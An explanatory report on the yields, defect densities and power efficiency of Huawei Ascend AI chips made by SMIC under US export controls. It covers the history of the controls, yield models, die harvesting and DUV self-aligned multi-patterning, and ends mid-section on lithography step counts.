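# Yield, defects and power efficiency of AI chips made by SMIC under export controls

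## SMIC, Huawei's AI chips and the export controls

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest chip manufacturer and the main domestic producer of the processors that Chinese companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The best known of these are the Ascend chips, designed by Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics group. SMIC's foreign rivals print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. As a result, a smaller share of its large chips work than at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading chip manufacturer, and the chips that do work use more electricity for the same computing.

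### From wafer to package

SMIC and TSMC are foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI, owns no chip factory and sends its designs to TSMC. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with thirty years' experience, compares this arrangement to a newspaper trade in which the newsroom and the printing press have become separate businesses.

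The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines lay a thin film on it, print a pattern into a light-sensitive coating (a step called lithography) and etch that pattern into the film. They repeat these steps for each layer, dozens of times over several months. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies, each a complete circuit with billions of transistors. Test equipment touches each die with fine probes to find out which ones work, and a saw then cuts the dies apart.

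A finished AI processor usually combines several kinds of dies, as the research group Epoch AI describes. A logic die does the arithmetic. Beside it, stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires. The logic die and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that contains only wiring, and the whole assembly is called a package. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one package put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. People use "chip" for both the die and the package, which makes counts ambiguous. A million packages of Huawei's Ascend 910C contain two million logic dies.

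Yield is the share of chips that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its dies work, so a lower yield raises the cost of each working die and reduces output. Epoch AI puts the 910C's logic die at about 665 mm², and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. In a hypothetical comparison, a 60% yield gives 48 working dies per wafer, enough for 24 two-die packages, while a 20% yield gives 16, enough for eight. At the lower yield, the silicon in each package costs three times as much, and the factory has to process three times as many wafers for the same output.

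Large dies have lower yields than small ones on the same production line because each has more area where a defect can occur, so a good yield on a phone processor is weak evidence of a good yield on an AI chip. Packaging causes further losses, and when a package fails, the working logic dies and scarce memory in it are lost too. A yield percentage is therefore meaningful only if its source specifies the chip and whether the yield was measured at wafer test or after packaging.

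Foundries sell their manufacturing technology in generations, or process nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm". The number once tracked a dimension of the transistor but is now only a label, so two companies' "7 nm" processes can differ a good deal. SMIC's successive 7 nm-class processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Transistor density is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI puts N+3, the densest process that SMIC has in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against roughly 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin processor. Newer nodes usually also use less energy per operation, so a company held back on density tends to fall behind on power efficiency as well.

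### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one large logic die. The 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, has two. The Ascend 950, which went into mass production in early 2026, also has two, but Huawei shrank them from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, and smaller dies are safer on a less mature process.

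The number of Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to how many good dies SMIC could make, because Huawei was also using dies from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls and relied on that stock through both years. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic and Korean memory inside the 910C. Shipments from 2026 on should be a better guide, as the stock runs down.

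SMIC also makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors, which compete with the Ascend for the same wafers. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave the Ascend a fairly low share of its advanced capacity in 2025 because small mobile dies were better business at its yields. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer whose processors are popular with ByteDance and others, also uses that capacity. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, lists Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX as suppliers whose hardware could run a model from the Chinese company SenseTime on the day it was released in November 2026. All of them need a foundry, and the rules described below leave Chinese designers of large AI chips few choices outside SMIC. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus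 from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects domestic products to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

SMIC may soon not be the only Chinese foundry making 7 nm chips. Huali, part of China's second-largest foundry group, Hua Hong, began 7 nm development in 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker. Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026). Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei is also equipping its own factories.

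### The controls from 2019 to 2025

Export controls both help and hurt SMIC. Rules that cut Huawei off from foreign foundries bring SMIC a customer, and rules that keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese buyers raise demand for the chips SMIC makes. But rules on chipmaking machines limit the quality and number of chips it can make.

Before 2018, American policy let firms throughout the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China by ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). No Chinese foundry has bought one since.

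In May 2020 the US Commerce Department claimed jurisdiction over chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. In December 2020 the department added SMIC to its Entity List, which meant that exports to SMIC needed a licence. It said it would by default refuse licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nm and below.

In October 2022 the restrictions expanded from named companies to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, barred sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold and of the American tools and expertise a Chinese factory would need to make advanced chips. In October 2023 it redrew the threshold, which Nvidia had stayed under by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and added more tools to the list. Ansari (2026) points out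 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules assume somebody can check who ends up with a chip and spot diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Huawei's acquisition of millions of TSMC dies supports this criticism.

The Netherlands restricted ASML's most advanced DUV machines, but as late as September 2025, Patel and colleagues noted, the company could still ship its older NXT:1980 scanners to China, and even to certain SMIC sites, though they are quite capable of 7 nm-class work. The same analysts describe a recurring lag in the controls. The United States announces a control but exempts allied countries that have their own regimes, and those allies follow six months later or never. In the meantime, Chinese buyers order years' worth of equipment. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between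 2024 and early 2026. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, repeats a count of 343 immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV, of which 270 are ASML scanners able to produce 7 nm processors. @lithos_graphein gives a similar figure of about 350. A shortage of DUV scanners in China is therefore not the obvious explanation for SMIC's limitations.

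On 2 December 2024, BIS placed export controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools, and added many Chinese companies to the Entity List. Companies had until 31 December to comply fully with the HBM controls. Samsung alone sent seven million stacks of HBM to China in the intervening month, by Patel and colleagues' count.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 addressed the route by which Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies. It requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip if the designer is neither approved nor authorised, unless certain evidence shows otherwise. In August 2026 a member of the US House of Representatives was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

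### What applies in December 2026

The limits on EUV machines, advanced chipmaking tools and HBM all remain, but policy on finished chips has been less steady. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The company's plans now seem to include little of that trade. Chen notes that Nvidia's forecast of 17 November 2026 assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the quarter.

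Two days after that forecast, a new American rule took effect. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing from data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a small installation by current standards, would reach that threshold. Data centres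 that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

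Another part of the November rule, which affects SMIC more directly, gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is restricted. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. Chinese firms will find it harder to have AI processors made in Taiwan, and SMIC is their most likely alternative.

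BIS took its most recent step on chipmaking tools in April 2026, when it sent letters telling at least a handful of equipment makers to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities that officials thought might make China's most sophisticated chips. Such letters can impose a licence requirement on particular companies without a general rule. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* names Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA as the companies believed to have received the letters. In September 2025 BIS issued a broader rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which matters for groups with as many subsidiaries as Huawei and SMIC. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January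 2027.

No new ban on DUV machines or their servicing is in force, but Congress is considering one in the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 2 April 2026. According to IO+, the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. According to @lithos_graphein, it would end all sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also ban servicing of those already there. Scanners need constant maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban could affect SMIC's current production as well as the factories it hopes to build.

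The Senate attached the bill to the annual defence bill. According to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), it was still awaiting a vote on 9 December 2026, and the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thinks the text is too broad and says it may have to wait until 2027.

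### What nobody outside SMIC knows

The size of the gaps in yield and power does not determine how far they slow the growth of AI computing in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100 equivalents that year. But Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both hold that the shortage of HBM limits Huawei more at present than the supply of logic dies. If they are right, a better yield at SMIC would make each Ascend cheaper without adding many to the total, at least until more HBM is available. Power consumption limits the buildout only where electricity or cooling is scarce or expensive.

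SMIC discloses no yields for its advanced processes, so every reported figure is either leaked or inferred from die size, the appearance of circuits under a microscope, company margins or shipment counts. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, and attribute this to an immature process, the export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. Their production forecast assumes lower yields than those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and they describe these assumptions as conservative. If SMIC's true yield were twice what a forecaster assumed, the same wafers would supply twice as many working dies as forecast.

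## How defect density and die size determine yield

Outsiders often estimate SMIC's yields by assuming a yield for a small chip and calculating what it implies for a large one. Epoch AI does this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die. It assumes that 70% of those dies work, and calculates that at the same defect density only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The calculation uses a standard model of how defects are distributed across a wafer, which tends to underestimate the yield of large dies.

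### Randomly scattered defects

A defect is any physical flaw that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that shorts two wires or a pinhole in an insulating film. The simplest model assumes that defects land independently and with equal probability anywhere on the wafer, and that a single defect makes a die fail. Leachman's *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014), a set of course notes from Berkeley, derives the yield from these assumptions.

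A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm². If the defect density, D0, is 0.26 per cm², the wafer carries about 184 defects. A die of 665 mm², the size used in the Ascend 910C, covers 0.94% of the wafer, so any one defect has a 99.06% chance of missing it. The die works only if all 184 miss, and 0.9906 multiplied by itself 184 times is about 0.18. For a die of area A on a wafer of area W, the yield is

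Y = (1 − A/W)^(D0·W)

and when the die is small compared with the wafer, this is almost exactly

Y = exp(−A·D0)

This is the Poisson model. A·D0 is the average number of defects per die, and the exponential is the probability that a die has none.

The formula can also be used to calculate defect density from yield. Since D0 = −ln(Y)/A, a 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield implies a D0 of 0.357/1.37, or 0.26 per cm². At that density, a 400 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 950, yields about 35%, a 665 mm² die 18% and an 800 mm² die 12%. The 800 mm² die has 5.8 times the area of the phone die, and all of it must be free of defects, so its yield is 0.7 to the power 5.8, or about 0.12.

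Leachman points out that defects from different manufacturing steps add up, so the yields of the steps multiply. If some extra steps add 0.05 defects per cm², the phone die's yield falls from 70% to 65%, and the factory loses 7% of its good dies. The 665 mm² die's yield falls from 18% to 13%, a loss of 28%. Extra steps therefore remove the largest share of good dies when the chips are largest, and SMIC's DUV processes need many extra steps.

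### Dies per wafer

A smaller die also fits on the wafer more times. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on chip design, gives the usual approximation for a wafer of diameter d:

N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term, which corrects for incomplete dies around the edge, is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. The formula gives about 80 dies per wafer for a 665 mm² die and 143 for a 400 mm² die.

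Dies are rarely square, so *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) found that formulas for dies per wafer should use the average of the die's width and height. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-die chips, instead fits dies onto a grid inside the usable part of the wafer. The logic die of the Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. About 85 fit on a grid if the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, so the formula's estimate of 80 is slightly low, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

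At a D0 of 0.26, a wafer gives about 14 good dies of 665 mm² or 51 good dies of 400 mm². The large dies total 9,400 mm² of working silicon and the small ones 20,200 mm², about twice as much. Packaged in pairs, the dies would make seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s, though each 950 contains only 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C. A wafer of phone dies would give about 320 good dies, with 44,000 mm² of working silicon. This helps to explain why SMIC found small mobile dies better business than the Ascend in 2025.

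### Why clustering helps large dies

The Poisson model assumes that defects land independently, but in practice they tend to cluster, because a scratch or a burst of particles damages one area of the wafer. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* reports that Murphy, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in 1964 that the Poisson formula did not always predict yields well, and that its predictions for large chips were far too low. Lecture notes from UMBC, a university in Maryland, illustrate the effect of clustering with a wafer of 22 dies. Scattered defects leave 12 dies working, whereas clustered defects leave 17, because many of them land on dies that are already defective.

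Murphy solved this by letting the defect density vary from place to place and averaging the Poisson yield over that variation. Suppose half of a factory's output has 0.10 defects per cm² and half has 0.42, keeping the average at 0.26. The phone die's yield rises only from 70% to 72%. The 665 mm² die's yield rises from 18% to 29%, because the increase to 51% in the cleaner half more than offsets the drop from an already low 18% in the dirtier half.

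If the densities follow a triangular distribution between zero and twice the average, the result is the Murphy model:

Y = [(1 − exp(−A·D0)) / (A·D0)]²

A more flexible distribution, the gamma, gives the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

Here α is the cluster parameter, and a low value means the defects are heavily clustered. According to Leachman, the formula is essentially the Poisson model when α is 10 or more and close to the Murphy model when α is 5. Bogdanov and colleagues put typical values between about 0.3 and 7. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American industry's 1997 technology road map adopted this model. It remains common in cost studies.

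The Ascend estimates depend heavily on the choice of model. Each row below uses the D0 that gives a 70% yield for the phone die under that row's model.

| Model | D0 per cm² | 400 mm² yield | 665 mm² yield | 800 mm² yield | Working silicon per wafer, 400 mm² dies relative to 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% | 2.1 times |
| Murphy | 0.27 | 38% | 22% | 17% | 1.9 times |
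| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.29 | 41% | 26% | 22% | 1.6 times |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 0.31 | 44% | 32% | 29% | 1.5 times |

Epoch AI's yield estimate for an 800 mm² die rises from 12% to 29% if defects are heavily clustered, under the same assumption about the phone chip. Leachman recommends the Poisson model for dies up to 25 mm² or for an average of less than one defect per die. The 910C's die is far larger and would average about 1.7 defects, so the Poisson estimate of 18% is better read as the low end of what a 70% phone chip yield implies.

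### Did Huawei shrink its dies for yield?

The Poisson model supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei went from 665 mm² to 400 mm² dies to improve yield, and the support is stronger the worse SMIC's process is. Under the model, the switch multiplies the area of working silicon per wafer by 1.07 × exp(2.65 × D0), where the 1.07 comes from less waste at the wafer's edge. That area grows by 40% at a D0 of 0.1, slightly more than doubles at 0.26, and quadruples at 0.5. A designer whose process has few defects loses much less working silicon by using large dies, as Nvidia does in Blackwell. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also argues that smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese AI chip companies reach reasonable yields.

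The die may also be smaller because SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its densest process, which fits the same circuits into less area. N+3 is also new and may have more defects than the process before it. If its D0 were 0.4 and the older process's were 0.26, a wafer would give 29 good 400 mm² dies, and the gain in working silicon would be only about a fifth. Improving yield would have been a sufficient reason to shrink the dies, but the die sizes alone do not prove that it was Huawei's reason.

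Huawei could have divided the logic further, into four dies of 200 mm², which would yield 59% each at a D0 of 0.26. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) shows why adding more dies brings diminishing benefits. In its cost model, the circuits that link the dies take up 10% of each die's area, and every extra die is another part that can fail in assembly. For an 800 mm² design on a 5 nm process, going from three dies to five reduced the cost of defects by less than 10%.

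### The yields between wafer and package

Factories also lose chips for reasons other than defects. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive processing. Handling can break a wafer, and a wrong recipe can ruin it. Wafer-test yield is the share of dies on the surviving wafers that work when probed, and the formulas above estimate the part of it that depends on defects. Some dies have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls these parametric failures, in which a continuously varying property falls outside its permitted range. Parametric yield is the share of defect-free dies that meet those limits. It depends partly on how strict the limits are, since a higher voltage can make some slow dies fast enough but increases their power use. Packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work.

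The overall yield is the product of the yields at each stage. Suppose 100 wafers of 400 mm² dies have a line yield of 95% and a parametric yield of 90%, both illustrative, and the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips. The 95 surviving wafers hold about 13,600 dies. About 4,800 have no defects, and 4,300 of those also meet their speed and power limits, enough for 2,150 Ascend 950s with two dies each. About 1,700 of these work after packaging. Someone could correctly quote this line's yield as 35% for defect-free dies, 32% for dies fit to package, or 24% for the whole process.

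That calculation pairs only dies that have passed their tests. If the factory packaged untested dies, a package would work only if both dies happened to be good, so the yield would be squared. With 35% of dies free of defects, only about 12% of pairs would work, the same as the Poisson yield of a single 800 mm² die. Splitting a large die in two therefore improves yield only if the manufacturer tests the halves separately and discards the bad ones. From a wafer of 143 dies, testing first gives 25 good pairs before packaging losses, while pairing at random gives about nine and wastes expensive memory on the other 62 packages. Epoch AI squares the yield when it estimates losses for stacked logic dies, and finds that about half of the stacks would work with phone dies but only about 1% with 800 mm² dies.

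Testing dies before packaging does not prevent losses during packaging. In Feng and Ma's model, every die has to bond successfully to the interposer, so the bonding yield is raised to the power of the number of dies. If each bond succeeds 98% of the time, a package with two logic dies and four HBM stacks has an 89% chance that all six bonds succeed, and the interposer must still bond to the board below it. At an 80% packaging yield, the factory needs 25% more good dies and memory stacks than end up in working products. Feng and Ma therefore favour building the interposer before attaching the dies, so that a faulty interposer does not ruin good dies.

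### Selling dies with faulty cores

So far, any die with a defect has been counted as lost. But AI processors consist largely of identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly weaker product, a practice called die harvesting. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) estimates the gain by applying the yield formula to each core separately.

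Yield at a given defect density depends on how many working cores the manufacturer requires. The 910B's die appears to have 25 cores. This example assumes that they fill half of its 665 mm² and that any defect in the other half, which holds shared circuits such as memory connections, is fatal. At a D0 of 0.26 under the Poisson model, the shared half is free of defects on 42% of dies, and each core has a 96.6% chance of working. If the manufacturer requires all 25 cores to work, 18% of dies are saleable, or 14 per wafer. If it requires at least 24, the share rises to 33%, or 27 per wafer. If it requires at least 20, the share reaches 42%, or 34 per wafer, which is the maximum because harvesting cannot save a die with a defect in its shared circuits.

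Harvesting also reduces the advantage of small dies. If the 950's cores likewise fill half of its die, harvesting could raise its yield from 35% to at most 59%, and its advantage in working silicon over a harvested 665 mm² die would fall from 2.1 times to about 1.5 times.

The evidence that Huawei harvests dies is suggestive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the second generation of the Ascend 910, the 910B, had fewer active AI cores than the first. It suggested that either low yields had forced Huawei to leave some cores off or Huawei had chosen a smaller die to get more from each wafer. Measurements reported by Tom's Hardware are evidence against a smaller die, since the original 910 had 32 cores on 456 mm² and the 910B is almost 50% larger. From the same measurements, the new die seems to have room for only 25 cores, which suggests that most of the drop was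 a design choice. If Huawei harvests dies, some versions of the 910B would have fewer than 25 active cores.

Huawei's Atlas 350, a later product, looks more like one built with harvested chips. This accelerator card uses the Ascend 950PR and reaches 1.56 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in 4-bit arithmetic, with up to 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the chip itself at 2 petaflops and 128 GB. The card therefore has 78% of the announced speed and 87.5% of the memory, as one would expect if Huawei were using chips with some parts switched off. But running the chip at a lower clock speed to limit the card's power would also reduce its arithmetic speed. The split between the 950PR and the 950DT is not evidence of harvesting, because Epoch AI reports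 that they share a compute die and differ in their memory.

### What the formulas cannot supply

The D0 of 0.26 depends entirely on Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield, so SMIC's actual D0 may differ. Even a reliable yield for one chip would leave D0 uncertain. Leachman notes that a single yield and die area do not determine the cluster parameter, and some losses have little to do with either defects or area. For example, a badly calibrated machine can spoil one region of every wafer. If such causes ruin a tenth of all dies regardless of size, a 70% phone chip yield implies a D0 of only 0.18, and the 665 mm² die yields 27% instead of 18%. Uneven films near the wafer's edge have the opposite effect because they ruin a larger share of large dies.

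Factories can separate these causes because they have maps of which dies failed on each wafer. In one method that Leachman describes, an engineer groups neighbouring dies into imaginary dies of two, three or four times the area and counts how many groups contain no failures. This shows how yield falls with area on a single product, and how much of the loss does not grow with area. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers has the maps needed to do this for SMIC's chips.

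Figures from other factories do not narrow the range much. Leachman and a colleague surveyed plants of five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003 and estimated D0 at 0.06 to 1.44 per cm² for eleven products made on much older processes. The factories reduced their yield losses by an average of 4% to 6.5% a month, depending on the process generation, so an estimate for SMIC could be out of date within a year. Feng and Ma assumed a D0 of 0.13 for TSMC's 7 nm process early in its production life, a value they inferred from public data. At that D0, the Poisson model gives yields of 84% for SMIC's phone die and 42% for its 665 mm² die. At a D0 of 0.5, it gives 50% and 4%. Knowing only that the phone chip's yield is between 50% and 84% therefore leaves a tenfold range in the possible output of large AI dies.

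## Printing fine circuits without EUV, and why it adds defects

SMIC's DUV scanners cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm-class chip in one exposure, so the foundry has to build them up through repeated coating and etching. Any foundry without EUV faces the same limit. The number of defects these extra steps add depends on how cleanly the foundry carries them out, and export controls affect that too.

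### What one exposure can print

A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure, and a lens shrinks the image onto the wafer. ASML gives the formula for the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k1 · λ/NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25.

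The limit on k1 comes from diffraction. Closely spaced lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to capture at least two neighbouring beams to reproduce the lines, because one beam alone gives even illumination with no pattern. For lines with a pitch p (the distance between their centres), the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The lens accepts a range of sines 2·NA wide, so the finest pitch is λ/(2·NA). If the lines and gaps are equally wide, the narrowest line is half that pitch, or 0.25·λ/NA.

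The best DUV scanners use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Their theoretical minimum pitch is therefore 71 nm, and the limit in production is a little higher. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives a resolution of 38 nm (a 76 nm pitch) for lines that all run in one direction, and 40 nm for patterns with lines in two directions. Standard EUV machines have a lower NA, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts their resolution at 13 nm.

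| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Finest pitch in theory | Finest pitch in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 71 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 20 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 12 nm | 16 nm |

Only some layers of a 7 nm-class chip need a pitch finer than 76 nm, the limit of a single DUV exposure. In N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process, the fins (thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors) have a pitch of 30 nm and the lowest wiring layers 40 nm, according to WikiChip's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*. The next five wiring layers have a pitch of 76 nm, so each can be printed with one exposure.

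### Doubling and quadrupling the lines

The most obvious way past the limit is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the rest in between. Its weakness is overlay, because the second exposure has to land midway between existing lines. At a 40 nm pitch with 20 nm gaps, a 2.5 nm error makes the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem by using one exposure and letting the thickness of a film set the spacing. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the sequence on test wafers that started with a pitch of 128 nm:

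1. A scanner prints lines at a 128 nm pitch, and an etch transfers them into a sacrificial layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with a thin, even film, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. A directional etch strips the film from the horizontal surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides. The remaining strips are the spacers.
4. A chemical etch dissolves the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the lines now have a pitch of 64 nm.

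Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses those spacers as a new set of mandrels and repeats the last three steps, which brings the pitch down to 32 nm. Intel's 10 nm process makes its fins this way, reducing the pitch from 136 nm to 68 nm and then to 34 nm. According to WikiChip's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018), SAQP needs only four more steps than SADP (three etches and a deposition) and no extra exposures.

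SADP can reduce a 76 nm pitch to 38 nm, and SAQP can reduce it to 19 nm. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) puts the practical limit of SAQP at 20 nm, finer than the 26 nm limit of a single EUV exposure. A foundry without EUV can therefore print lines as fine as those on the most advanced chips, but it has difficulty turning them into circuits.

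Spacers form only long parallel lines, and because the film wraps around each mandrel, pairs of lines join at the ends. A circuit needs thousands of separate short wires, so the foundry uses cut masks, which expose the places where a line should end, or block masks, which stop a wire from forming there. Cuts too close together for the scanner to resolve have to go on separate masks, so a layer whose lines needed only one exposure can need several more. Closely spaced vias, the vertical connections between layers, also have to be split across masks. For a wiring layer of a 5 nm-class process, the Belgian research centre imec kept DUV and SAQP for the lines and used EUV for the blocks, which suggests that EUV helps most with cutting.

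### What goes wrong

SAQP turns small errors in the first exposure into larger ones in the finished pattern. To make final lines and gaps that are all 16 nm wide, the mandrels must be 48 nm wide at a pitch of 128 nm. If they come out at 50 nm, the final gap where each mandrel stood grows to 18 nm, and the gap midway between mandrels shrinks to 14 nm. The 2 nm error has become a 4 nm difference between gaps, repeated across the whole exposed area. A first spacer film that is 1 nm too thick also takes 2 nm from the gap between mandrels. Engineers call this uneven spacing pitch walk. In a wiring layer, it raises the risk of a short circuit between some wires. In a layer of fins, Pflüger and colleagues note, small differences in spacing can cause large differences in how deep the next etch goes.

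The cut masks reintroduce overlay error. In the same pattern, the best cut is 32 nm wide and extends 8 nm past each side of its wire. If it lands more than 8 nm off target, it leaves part of the wire intact and cuts into the neighbouring wire. Overlay error, pitch walk, and any error in the cut's size and shape must together stay within that 8 nm margin. For wires at a 76 nm pitch, the margin would be 19 nm.

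Overlay errors of the size ASML publishes use up much of the smaller margin. In a 2015 announcement, ASML gave 1.2 nm for the NXT:1980Di when a wafer returns to the same chuck in the same machine. China could still buy scanners from this family in 2025. For a later version, the NXT:1980Fi, ASML gives 2.5 nm between different machines. If two cut masks each miss an earlier layer by 2.5 nm, independently, they will typically miss each other by about 3.5 nm. EUV scanners need fewer exposures and also align better. An ASML road map published by EUV Litho lists 1.1 nm and 0.9 nm between machines for two recent EUV models.

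Etching also causes damage because no etch removes only the material it should. The etch that opens the spacers also wears down their tops. The etch that removes the mandrels can cut into the layer underneath, leaving the surface lower on one side of a spacer than the other, and the next etch carries that unevenness deeper. Tall, thin spacers can also lean or collapse once the mandrels supporting them are gone.

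Every deposition, etch and cleaning step is also another chance for a particle to land on the wafer, and a particle that breaks one mandrel spoils the four final lines made from it. The water in an immersion scanner can leave defects too, and ASML redesigned the part of the NXT:1980Fi that controls the water, partly to reduce them.

EUV also causes defects. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains a fourteenth as many photons. Where too few happen to land, a line can break or a hole can fail to open. A foundry that switches to EUV replaces the defects that come from many steps with these random ones, which it has to learn to control.

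### How small losses add up

ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm process with DUV immersion and 9 with EUV alone, according to *7nm lithography choices* in Semiconductor Engineering. ASML had EUV machines to sell, and no foundry has made 7 nm chips with EUV alone, so the difference of 25 is an upper bound on the extra lithography steps SMIC needs at that node without EUV. Each exposure also requires other process steps. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes one Intel wiring layer that takes three exposures and more than 40 process steps, or about 13 steps per exposure. At that rate, 25 more exposures would mean roughly 300 more steps.

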